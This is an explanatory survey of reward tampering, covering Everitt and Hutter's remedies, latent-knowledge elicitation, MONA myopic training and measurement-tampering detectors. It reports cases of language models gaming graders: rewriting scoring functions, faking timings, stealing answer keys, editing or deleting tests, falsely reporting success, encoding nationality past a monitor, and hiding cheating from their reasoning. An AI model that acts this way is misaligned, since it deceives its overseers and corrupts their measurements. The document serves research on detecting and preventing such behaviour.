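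No general solution has appeared. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest (it reports what it believes) exactly when its answers are true. Evaluators who always judged answers correctly could therefore give such an agent an incentive to be honest. However, the paper also proves that correct evaluations during training aren't enough to guarantee an honest agent afterwards if the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others.

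The theorem doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents for reasons other than their performance, or methods that succeed with high probability. It also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so the proof leaves aside the additional problem of translating between positions and human categories.

Experiments give more encouraging results when researchers know what they are looking for. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) used probes to study what a network represented about poker, a game with hidden cards, including definite facts, such as the rank of a hand, and uncertain quantities, such as a player's equity (roughly the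 chance of winning). A small neural network made a more accurate probe than a linear classifier. But researchers can calculate the right answers in poker and use them to train the probe, whereas nobody has the right answers for the cases that matter in the SmartVault.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the methods that worked best had the researchers write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret without looking inside the model. The secrets were facts that people can easily state, so this success doesn't show that the same methods could translate an unfamiliar representation.

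*MechELK* (2026) examines the internals of language models and reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output was wrong or evasive. That rate might be useful for auditing a model, but it would be much less reassuring in a reward function, because an agent searching for high reward would tend to find plans that the function evaluated incorrectly.

Some researchers already take rewards from a model's internal states. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such method helps to pick the best of several sampled answers, but that earlier work had not established how hidden states organise the information that predicts reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which quality to expect, and asks at deployment for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator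 would approve. The model has to extrapolate from imperfect evaluators to a perfect one, and it might learn to satisfy a careful but fallible person instead.

On its Alignment Science Blog in 2026, Anthropic cited eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise task, unlike alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure. Without a benchmark, a researcher can't easily tell whether a new method has found what the model believes or only what people expect to hear.

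ARC has moved to a more basic question. According to *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, it wants to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour in new situations, and then define better training objectives. The director thinks such explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Nobody can yet predict, by analysing the workings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without running it, how often it will solve a given type of mathematics problem.

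In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC described how the hoped-for method would work. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms. For now, the contest concerns simple networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything about diamonds or cameras.

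## Why neither remedy does the work of the other

Computing reward from the agent's beliefs addresses input tampering, but an agent that can access the reward function's code can still edit it, and has as much incentive to do so as before. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function has no reason to edit that function, but still has as much to gain from feeding it false inputs.

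### One action, four designs

Take a made-up case in which the goal area is empty, the scoring program gives 1 for each diamond there, and the agent has a single action left. It can do one of the following:

- work, which delivers a diamond with probability 0.8
- rewrite the program so that it outputs 10 whatever it receives
- tape the camera so that it shows four diamonds when there are none.

The designer chooses whether the agent judges the outcome by the program in force now or the one that will be in force after the action, and whether the program scores the camera's image or the agent's beliefs about the goal area. The table gives the value of each action under each design.

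| Program that judges the outcome | What it scores | Work | Rewrite | Tape | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Camera image | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | Rewrites |
| Present | Camera image | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | Tapes |
| Future | Beliefs | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | Rewrites |
| Present | Beliefs | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Works |

The first row shows the standard agent, which maximises the reward it will observe. Working is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in every row, because an agent that works tampers with neither the program nor the camera. The designs therefore behave identically in any test where they cannot tamper.

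Rewriting the reward program is worth 10 whenever the future program computes the reward. That program ignores its input, so its output is the same whether the input is an image or a belief. The present program would return 0 for either an image of an empty goal area or a belief that the area is empty.

Taping up a picture doesn't alter the program, so the present and future programs are the same and choosing between them has no effect. An image of four diamonds scores 4, but the agent's belief scores 0 because the agent knows it put up a picture.

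Each remedy sets one column to zero and leaves the other unchanged. In the influence diagram, judging by the present program removes the arrow from Θ^R_2 to the reward, and scoring beliefs removes the arrow from O_2 to the reward. The two arrows are on separate paths, so removing one leaves the other path intact. The zeros also don't depend on how much reward the tampering would produce. Even if the edited program returned a million, rewriting would still be worth 0 in the second and fourth rows.

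A designer who adds the remedies one at a time could misread the results. If she starts by basing reward on the agent's beliefs, the agent keeps rewriting its reward function as before, and she may conclude that the change was useless. If she starts by having the agent judge plans by its present reward function, it stops rewriting the function but tapes the camera instead of working.

### What the last row takes for granted

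The agent in the last row works only if its predictions are good. Suppose it wrongly assigns probability q to taping producing four real diamonds. Taping is then worth 4q, which exceeds 0.8 once q is above 0.2, so the agent tapes its camera, believing that it is doing its job. The program must also find diamonds in the agent's beliefs without confusing them with pictures of diamonds. Finally, the agent has to use its current beliefs about the goal area, since otherwise it could gain by causing itself to hold false beliefs later.

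The present program must also reward the right thing. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an elevator whose reward is minus the total time people spend waiting for it. The elevator maximizes this reward by picking people up quickly and never letting them out. None of the four designs would prevent this policy, because it games the reward without modifying the program or falsifying its information about the waiting passengers.

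An agent that takes only one action has no later decisions to plan for. In a longer episode, an agent that plans for how a changed program would affect its later choices has a reason to lock out the people who might correct it.

### A punishment that never arrives

A designer might hope that a history-based reward function would deal with both kinds of tampering. The agent's history includes the actions it used to break into the computer, so the function could give a reward of 0 from then on.

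A reward function can't penalize an agent that has replaced it. Suppose the function gives 1 per step until the agent first departs from the correct policy, and 0 afterwards. Following the policy for twenty steps earns 20. If the agent instead uses its first action to replace the function with one that gives 10 per step, starting from the second step, it earns 10 × 19 = 190. The original function would have given 0 for those steps, but it is no longer running.

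The threat does deter an agent that judges the future by its present reward function. When such an agent considers the rewriting plan, it applies its present function to the record it expects to produce, gets 0, and prefers the plan that scores 20. So a history-based reward function needs the same protection against rewriting as a belief-based one.

### Why not freeze the camera too?

If judging the future by the present program removes the motive to edit it, the designer could try the same with the camera. The agent would judge a future state S_k by the picture that the present, untaped camera would take of it:

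R(O(S_k; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t).

In the example, this gives 0.8 for working and 0 for both kinds of tampering, as in the last row of the table. Everitt and Hutter agree that it would solve the problem in principle. They don't recommend it because the relation between the world and the camera's image is usually very complex and outside the designer's control, whereas the scoring program typically runs on a computer nearby.

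This reason is practical, so it should weaken when a good simulator of the sensor is available. Suppose a graphics engine can draw what a warehouse robot's camera would show for any arrangement of the boxes it moves. The designer can then give the robot a frozen camera, and the robot gains nothing by covering the real one.

Even then, the agent must translate its predictions about the future warehouse into positions the engine can draw. If it can, the designer could usually skip the picture and write a program that checks the positions directly. The simulator is more useful when the scoring program is a neural network trained on photographs, perhaps of tidy and untidy shelves, and nobody can express "tidy" in coordinates.

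The designer also has to specify what belongs to the frozen observation function. If the robot leans a sheet of cardboard against the camera, an engine that treats the cardboard as one more object will draw the camera's view as a brown rectangle. The remedy works only if the cardboard counts as part of the observation function. Freezing also preserves the camera's current blind spots, much as freezing a faulty program preserves its faults. If the camera now points at the north wall, every plan would be judged by its view of that wall, and the robot could pile the boxes up in the south.

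The contrast can also be reversed. When a person gives the reward, the designer can't copy the reward function and must first build a model of that person's judgment. When a program scores a simulated world, anyone may be able to query its sensor. The case for two different remedies therefore depends on which parts of the chain a designer can query, and in most physical systems the designer can query the program.

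### A test with a switch and a bucket

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging change by present values into a practical training method. Their agent learns from stored experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Before storing a new one, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores the policies of both copies with its present estimate of return,

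Ĝ_n = Σ_{t=0}^{n−1} γ^t R_ψ(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q_θ(s_n, a_n).

Here R_ψ is a learned model of the reward, Q_θ is the learned value of everything after step n, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

One of the test worlds is a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In another, the agent's task is to water tomatoes. This world contains a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. The switch changes the reward function, and the bucket falsifies what the agent sees. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, the method performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward.

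For the tomatoes, however, the researchers supplemented the agent's learned reward model with a model of the world without the delusion, which the agent used to score the two policies. They describe no such addition for the switch. Without this second model, a frozen reward model would presumably have given a high reward for a screen full of watered tomatoes.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same limit. If each policy's estimated return is within ε of its true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, because the errors in the two estimates add up to at most 2ε. But an estimate based on a delusion could be off by far more than any useful ε.

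To save computation, the agent runs the comparison only when the reward it receives differs noticeably from the reward its model predicted. This works for the switch, because the model predicts −1 for a rock and the agent receives +10. But a perfect forgery might produce no difference, because the program and the model would both score the forged picture as if it were real. The researchers report that the shortcut didn't change their conclusions in these worlds.

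The method also needs untampered experience to start with. In the gridworlds, this came from versions without the switch or the bucket. As the 2019 paper points out, planning with a learned model of reward can look just like judging by the present reward function, but a model trained on a few tampered rewards will learn to predict more of them, and the agent will then plan to tamper. The method therefore keeps those rewards out of the model's training data.

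### The combined agent

Everitt and Hutter point out that a designer can use their remedies separately or in various combinations. A single agent could combine belief-based reward, the present reward function and TI-ignoring planning. At each time t, the agent updates its beliefs from its record and considers every policy it might follow until the end of the episode. It picks the policy π with the highest expected value of

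R(B_{t+1}; Θ^R_t) + … + R(B_m; Θ^R_t),

takes that policy's first action, and starts again. The belief states B replace the camera's images, which removes the motive to falsify them. The parameter Θ^R_t keeps the same time index throughout, which removes the motive to make the function more generous. And because the agent is TI-ignoring, it predicts the future as if it would follow π to the end, so it has no reason to resist correction.

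The remedies can be combined because they alter different steps in the decision. Decision theory separates predicting what each policy will lead to from evaluating those outcomes. Ignoring future changes of goal affects the prediction. The other two remedies affect the evaluation, one by fixing its parameter and the other by changing its input. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter had already matched separate tools to separate sources of misalignment and combined them into designs for whole agents.

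The combined agent still has the weaknesses of its parts. For example, it will walk across a tile that reverses its reward function if the tile lies on the shortest route. The 2019 paper suggests penalizing the agent for stepping on such tiles, since even a TI-ignoring agent would try to avoid the penalty. The paper leaves open whether anyone could write an equivalent penalty for a complicated environment, and suggests that experiments may be the best way to find out.

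If people train the reward function while the agent works, the function must also be accurate enough at every moment to reject any plan that would take control away from them. For this case, the 2019 paper suggests running several differently designed agents together and letting them vote on or veto each other's plans. One agent would be TI-ignoring, and the others would use direct or counterfactual learning.

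Where a standard agent's reward depends on something the agent can corrupt, most of the remedies make the reward depend instead on the current version of that thing or on a hidden variable the agent can't influence. The present reward function is a current version, and the hidden variable can be the intended reward function, which the direct learner tries to infer from feedback. The counterfactual learner also fits this pattern, since it applies its current learning method to feedback from a course of events that its actions can't alter.

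The pattern fits the camera example less well. The diamond's true position is hidden, but the agent can influence it, and its task is to do so. The agent can't change the present model it uses to predict that position. Belief-based reward therefore protects against tampering only as well as the model distinguishes moving the diamond from changing what the camera shows.

Remedies of this kind don't prevent every way of inflating reward. The theory assumes that time comes in fixed steps, and the 2019 paper warns that an agent might manipulate those steps. Suppose a diamond is in place from the fourth step of a ten-step episode and earns a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 7. If the agent could then double the speed of the clock that counts the steps, the same stretch of real time would contain 14 steps and the total would be 14. This plan would score higher under the agent's current reward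 function, and all of the agent's beliefs would be true.

### Locking the reward process away

Designers could instead put the reward process out of reach, for example by encrypting the program or running it on a computer the agent can't access. Everitt and Hutter don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

Suppose a tampering attempt succeeds with probability p and earns nothing if it fails. With the table's numbers, rewriting the program is worth 10p to the standard agent, which exceeds the 0.8 from working once p is above 0.08. If the edited program could return 1,000, a 1 in 1,250 chance of success would match honest work. The camera can show at most four diamonds, so taping is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.2. The lock on the program therefore has to be much stronger than the lock on the camera, and a more capable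 agent will have a higher p for both. The value of p makes no difference to the agent in the last row, because successful tampering is worth nothing to it.

There is still a good case for locks. The designer doesn't have to decide which kind of tampering to expect, and locks work with any training method, including those that don't let the designer specify how the agent evaluates its plans. Locks also prevent accidental tampering, because a TI-ignoring agent can't stumble across a tile that it can't reach.

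*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) shows how much it can help to make tampering impossible. Its agents have bounded rewards modelled on bodily needs, which they can satisfy. In one set of gridworld tasks, agents with an extra action for tampering solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20, a larger drop than the researchers had predicted. But they made tampering impossible by deleting an action from the game, which isn't an option for a robot with an arm or a program with network access.

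*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends isolation more strongly. It argues that ordinary reward hacking calls for better-specified rewards, whereas wireheading calls for architectures in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. The second condition is harder to meet because it has to hold for whatever the agent may learn to do later.

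Locks can be combined with the other remedies, and the table suggests how to divide the effort. If an agent uses its present reward function but applies it to camera images, the designer can concentrate on guarding the camera, because the agent still has a motive to tamper with it. She can't use encryption to hide the reward function completely, because the agent must be able to run it on its predictions. She could give the agent a copy to consult and keep the original where the agent can't change it, though the copy would also help the agent find inputs that the function overrates.

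The camera is harder to guard than the program. The program can be locked away, but the camera has to view the place where the agent works, and the agent can put things there. The 2019 paper mentions a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to position its hand so that it only appeared to a human observer to be grasping it. A lock on the camera would not have helped, because the agent fooled the observer without touching the camera.

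## What trained language models have done

The agents in Everitt and Hutter's gridworlds are programmed to plan for maximum reward, and each kind of tampering has its own tile on the grid. Language models aren't explicitly programmed to plan this way, and any tampering would involve ordinary scoring software. So it isn't obvious that the theory's categories will fit what language models do, or that its remedies will work on them.

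Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, especially programming tasks. The model writes code, and a scoring program runs it on some tests, may also time it, and turns the result into the reward. The scoring program and its tests correspond to the office robot's scrap-counting program, and the outputs and running times correspond to the camera's picture. The model often works on the same computer as the scoring program, so it may be able to interfere with the program and its tests or with the outputs and running times.

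### An altered scorer and an altered clock

Both kinds of interference appear in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which tests what AI models can do, uses "reward hacking" for any way of cheating on a task. Most of the paper's examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

When asked to solve a programming-contest problem, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reports success, and submitted a trivial program. This corresponds to reward function tampering, because the new function would have given the program full marks even with accurate information about it.

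Another task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer and measured its running time. o3 interfered with the timing so that its program appeared to finish almost instantly. This corresponds to RF-input tampering, because the rule for turning time into a score stayed the same but the time it received was wrong. In the same run, o3's program also found and returned the answer that the scorer had already calculated. Copying the answer is gaming, because it altered nothing and the scorer received a correct answer and marked it as correct.

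In a third example, which is harder to classify, o3 altered the comparison between its answer and the correct one so that any answer would match. If the comparison is part of the scorer, o3 tampered with the reward function. But the altered comparison came with the submitted answer, and the scorer would still have marked an ordinary answer correctly, which suggests input tampering. Unlike a photograph of a floor, submitted software can carry code that changes how the scoring program works. The classification depends on where the designer draws the boundary between the reward function and its input. Either way, the obvious fix is to reduce the answer to plain numbers before comparing it.

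None of this was strictly reward tampering. METR points out that its evaluations give the model no reward, and it treats the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training, where similar behaviour presumably did earn reward. In these evaluations, the categories therefore apply to the score, which stands in for the reward.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder and the surrounding software was different. If reading the scoring function led to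 more cheating, that is a drawback of query access, which requires the designer to let the agent consult its reward function.

The true rates may be higher. METR compared two ways of finding cheating, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another language model read the records. On one set of runs by an older model, the two methods together found five cases and agreed on only two.

o3 often seemed to know what its users wanted. METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version.

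| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between the rows could easily be chance. But the instructions clearly didn't stop the cheating. By contrast, METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to attempt its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores. (It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.)

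### Stolen answers

Much of the cheating that researchers reported in 2026 belongs to neither kind of tampering. Rogero (2026) collects recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. On an early version of one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time, attempting to steal the grading material in various ways. On a web-browsing benchmark, the same model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answers online. It obtained them in two runs and failed in sixteen. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming tasks, and the auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up 63% of the successful solutions.

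A model that finds the answer key leaves the scorer alone and gives it a correct answer, which the scorer correctly gives full marks. These cases are gaming because the fault lies in the scoring method, which gives the same marks whether the model worked out the answer or looked it up. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, according to Rogero, but such a break-in does not by itself tamper with the scorer or its input.

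Some behaviour outside tests comes closer to falsifying an input. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce searched real conversations with coding agents for cases where the agent lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on its work. In nearly 2% of the conversations, this behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. If a developer later trains on users' ratings, a false report of success would be a falsified input to the user giving the rating. Disabling a check could instead count as changing the reward function, if the check's result was part of the score.

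Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a different classification in their survey of the field. They sort cases by what the model exploits: superficial features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the environment in which the evaluation takes place. The environment category includes rewritten tests, reward tampering, and tricks with camera angles, so it combines changes to the function with changes to its input. Their formal model has a single proxy reward r̃ for an answer y to a prompt x, and measures its error as

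Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is the reward the developers really want to give. Like a single corruption function, this can represent any undeserved reward but can't show which component produced it.

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. The survey's category of judge weaknesses includes a case that the gridworlds don't cover, in which an answer contains text that the judge treats as instructions. The judge's input is accurate, because it receives exactly what the model wrote. If the developers built a judge that is easily swayed, the model has gamed it. But if they were relying on being the only ones who could instruct the judge, the answer broke an intended-RF condition and changed how the judge scores. This would be reward function tampering, even though the model only submitted an answer.

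### A shorter horizon

*MONA* proposes a remedy that works on a different principle from Everitt and Hutter's. In its gridworld, an agent can get more reward by pushing a box in front of a camera, which keeps the episode from ending when the first box falls into the hole. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so it attracts an ordinary agent only because that agent also counts later rewards.

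Under MONA, the agent doesn't count them. In each state s it picks the action a with the highest value of

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. Foresight now comes from the overseer. Unless the overseer sees some use in blocking the camera, the agent has no reason to do it.

The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of future steps it took into account. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, it could do the task at some horizons without learning to block the camera. The approval came from a policy that already solved the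 task as intended, which a designer with a new problem wouldn't have.

The researchers also tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one experiment, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write the same trivial test ten times and then a program that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA trained each step only on that step's own reward, so the test-writing step was no longer rewarded for making the tests easy for the later program to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

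Here the model was allowed to write the tests that formed part of its reward function. Writing trivial tests was reward function tampering if the designer was relying on the tests to represent the problem, because it broke an intended-RF condition, but it was gaming if she assumed only that the tests would be correct. The gridworld agent that stayed away from its user was hard to classify for the same reason.

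In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored above this limit with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its decisions changed too. This was gaming, because the monitor received the full summary but did not detect that its wording encoded nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about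 as well as it could without using nationality.

The coded summaries returned when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer in advance rather than how well it turned out.

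Everitt and Hutter's remedies change which reward function evaluates the future or what information it scores. A short horizon changes neither, so it works equally well against tampering with the function and with the input, provided that the tampering increases reward only at a later step. It doesn't help if the agent can tamper and benefit within one step. o3 could alter a scorer and submit its answer in the same piece of code, and if the designer treats that code as a single step, MONA doesn't remove the motive to tamper. The model also still has a motive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

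### Detecting false measurements

A designer who can't remove an agent's motive to falsify an input might still be able to detect the falsification. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing this. It defines measurement tampering as subverting several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good.

The simplest collection is a version of the vault and diamond example that Christiano and colleagues used to explain hidden knowledge. Each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements then check whether the vault contains something that shines like a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something described as a diamond. When all three are positive, the example is a "real positive" if the diamond is there and a "fake positive" if it is gone.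 In a fake positive, a hard rock may have replaced the diamond and the protector may have falsified the other two measurements.

The detector's designer knows the truth only for simple examples, in which nobody could have tampered, and has only the measurements for the rest. Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked inside the models for signs that would separate real positives from fake ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%.

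One method uses partly failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If two measurements report a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably tampered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the model's internal activity in such cases, then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed. This can work if the model's internal activity is similar when tampering succeeds and when it partly fails.

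On the vault examples, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that none of the four came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but in a summary they write that all four did. In a collection of stories about an AI system trying to meet a profit target, the method that used failed tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and some other methods did worse than guessing. In the most realistic collection, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, no method made much progress.

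Roger and colleagues' "measurement tampering" doesn't match either of Everitt and Hutter's categories. Falsifying a check of the diamond's hardness is RF-input tampering if the reward function is the rule that combines the three checks. In another of their examples, a model forces its unit tests to pass, which changes the reward function if the tests are that function. Their collection of faulty programs contains no tampering. One program is supposed to add two numbers but only doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 because they are too weak to catch the error, not because it altered anything.

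The researchers wrote or generated the examples in this work, and no model chose to tamper. The results therefore show how well a detector recognizes descriptions of tampering, not whether it would catch a model that had learned to tamper through training. Later detectors work on models that actually cheat. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites classifiers of this kind that catch some cheating that people or models miss when they read the written reasoning. Developers train those classifiers on examples of cheating, and they might not have examples of a new kind.

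Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tried to avoid using such examples. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and calculated the average difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story. They then measured how strongly this "task badness" pattern appeared while a model worked on programming problems with contradictory tests. The honest response is to report that the problem is impossible, but models often edited or deleted the tests against their instructions, which corresponds to reward function tampering.

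In Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. It then faded almost to the level seen in solvable problems. On one problem, subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern from the model's internal activity reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 39%, and the model spent longer trying honest fixes. On another, adding the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

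The pattern would be an unreliable alarm for cheating. Most honest runs also reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, the pattern appeared equally in runs that cheated and runs that failed honestly. Subtracting a large amount of the pattern stopped Qwen from cheating on the first problem, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then kept reporting that failing tests had passed. If those reports showed what the model believed, a reward based on its beliefs would have been high for broken code.

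### Do trained models pursue reward?

Everitt and Hutter's diagrams show what an agent would have reason to do if it maximised reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that trained networks need not maximise reward. In policy gradient methods, reward appears only in the rule that updates the network, where it sets how strongly training reinforces each action. The rule does not require the network to represent reward or pursue it.

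A robot that earns reward for picking up scraps may acquire a tendency to pick up scraps. If it never edits its scoring program during training, training never strengthens a tendency to edit it, however much reward the edit would bring. A robot that understood how such an edit would change its later training might even avoid it, because it cares about scraps and would expect the edit to make it stop collecting them. On this view, the path from an action through the reward function to reward describes what training could reinforce, not what the trained robot aims at.

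The objection is a reason not to infer a model's motive from a reward-based diagram, but it doesn't imply that models won't tamper. If a model comes across a way to alter its tests during training and earns reward for doing so, training will make it more likely to do it again. Rogero calls this almost tautologically true. Language models also start out knowing a lot about software and tests, so they don't need to discover tampering by accident, as a gridworld agent does.

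Another reply is that a model may benefit from representing its grader. A model trained on thousands of different tasks could learn a separate habit for each, but it might do better by working out what each grader rewards and then doing that. Cohen makes a similar argument about an agent that has to play many unfamiliar video games. The evidence on whether training produces such a model is mixed.

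Some of the cheating METR observed looks like habit. o3 cheated in evaluations that gave no reward. In many runs of one task, a model wrongly assumed that the task came with answers and tried to read them. A model that had learned to look for answer files might well do this even if it wasn't seeking reward. But a model that was seeking reward and couldn't tell an evaluation from training would also have cheated in both cases, so these observations don't show which explanation is right.

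Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain ways of fetching solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands. Such persistence is harder to explain as a fixed habit, and the agents seem to have been pursuing a goal. That goal could have been to pass the task, regardless of whether passing led to reward. The Qwen experiments on contradictory tests have the same limitation. They show that a state associated with failure contributes to cheating, but they don't test what goal the cheating served.

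*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports the most direct test. According to Rogero's summary, the researchers trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and about what the grading algorithm preferred, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so increasingly as its training progressed. This is difficult to explain by habits that ignore the grader, since the experiment changed the model's information about the grader.

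A model that sides with the grader against the user may or may not want to change the grader. It might try to satisfy its current grader, much as a current-RF agent tries to satisfy its current reward function. It would then exploit that grader's mistakes but have no reason to replace it. Or it might want a high score from whatever grader is in force at the end, as a standard agent does, and would then gain by replacing the current one. Researchers could distinguish the two by offering a model the chance to install a more generous grader and seeing whether it does. o3's replacement of a marking function suggests that it sometimes would, although that could also be a trick it learned in training.

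None of this evidence shows that language models maximise reward in the full sense that the theory assumes, with a plan that covers every later step. But a model can tamper without doing so. A designer who removes a motive from the diagram may therefore not remove a habit that earlier training produced. The MONA paper similarly says that its method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, but that a model that has acquired a character of its own might still pursue tricks that its training never encouraged.

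### Which remedies have reached language models

None of these experiments applied current-RF optimisation to a language model. A language model trained by policy gradients has no separate step at which it scores predicted futures, and the training loop applies whatever reward it receives. The closest substitute is a check that Opryshko and colleagues tested on gridworlds and simulated robots. Before the agent learns from a suspicious experience, the check compares two copies of the agent. Training extra copies of a large language model for many such comparisons would take a lot of compute.

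Belief-based reward has come somewhat closer. Roger and colleagues hoped that a classifier that could tell from a model's internals whether the diamond was really there could remove the incentive to falsify measurements, but they tested their classifiers only as detectors, not as rewards.

None of these experiments used the counterfactual or direct forms of uninfluenceable learning either. Decoupled approval, which asks the supervisor about one action while the agent takes another, worked in a simulated 3D world. The most similar method in the experiments with Gemini was the approval based on a frozen copy's decision, which allowed the coded summaries to return. It differs slightly from decoupled approval because the approval depended on what happened after the model's own action.

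Myopic training with approval is the only remedy motivated by influence diagrams that these researchers tested on language models. Each test episode had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because it probably reduces performance and developers can still find and fix most cheating in other ways.

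In practice, developers mostly use those other ways. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit, a form of isolation, reduces cheating. Doing this becomes more difficult as models learn to look for gaps. Some developers also use "inoculation prompting", in which they tell the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed. The model then isn't disobeying when it cheats, so training doesn't reward disobedience. Rogero reports that this has had some success but also has gaps, and that nobody understands well why it works. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else the model learns from tampering, but it doesn't remove the motive to change a reward function or falsify its input.

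METR warns that penalising a model when a monitor detects cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero describes models that continued to cheat but kept it out of their written reasoning. An agent in the simulated 3D world had similarly evaded its tampering detector. METR suggests using the monitor to find the fault in the scoring function, then repairing it instead of punishing the model.

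Repairs can also move the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and subtracted a penalty for length:

R̃ = R_RM − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

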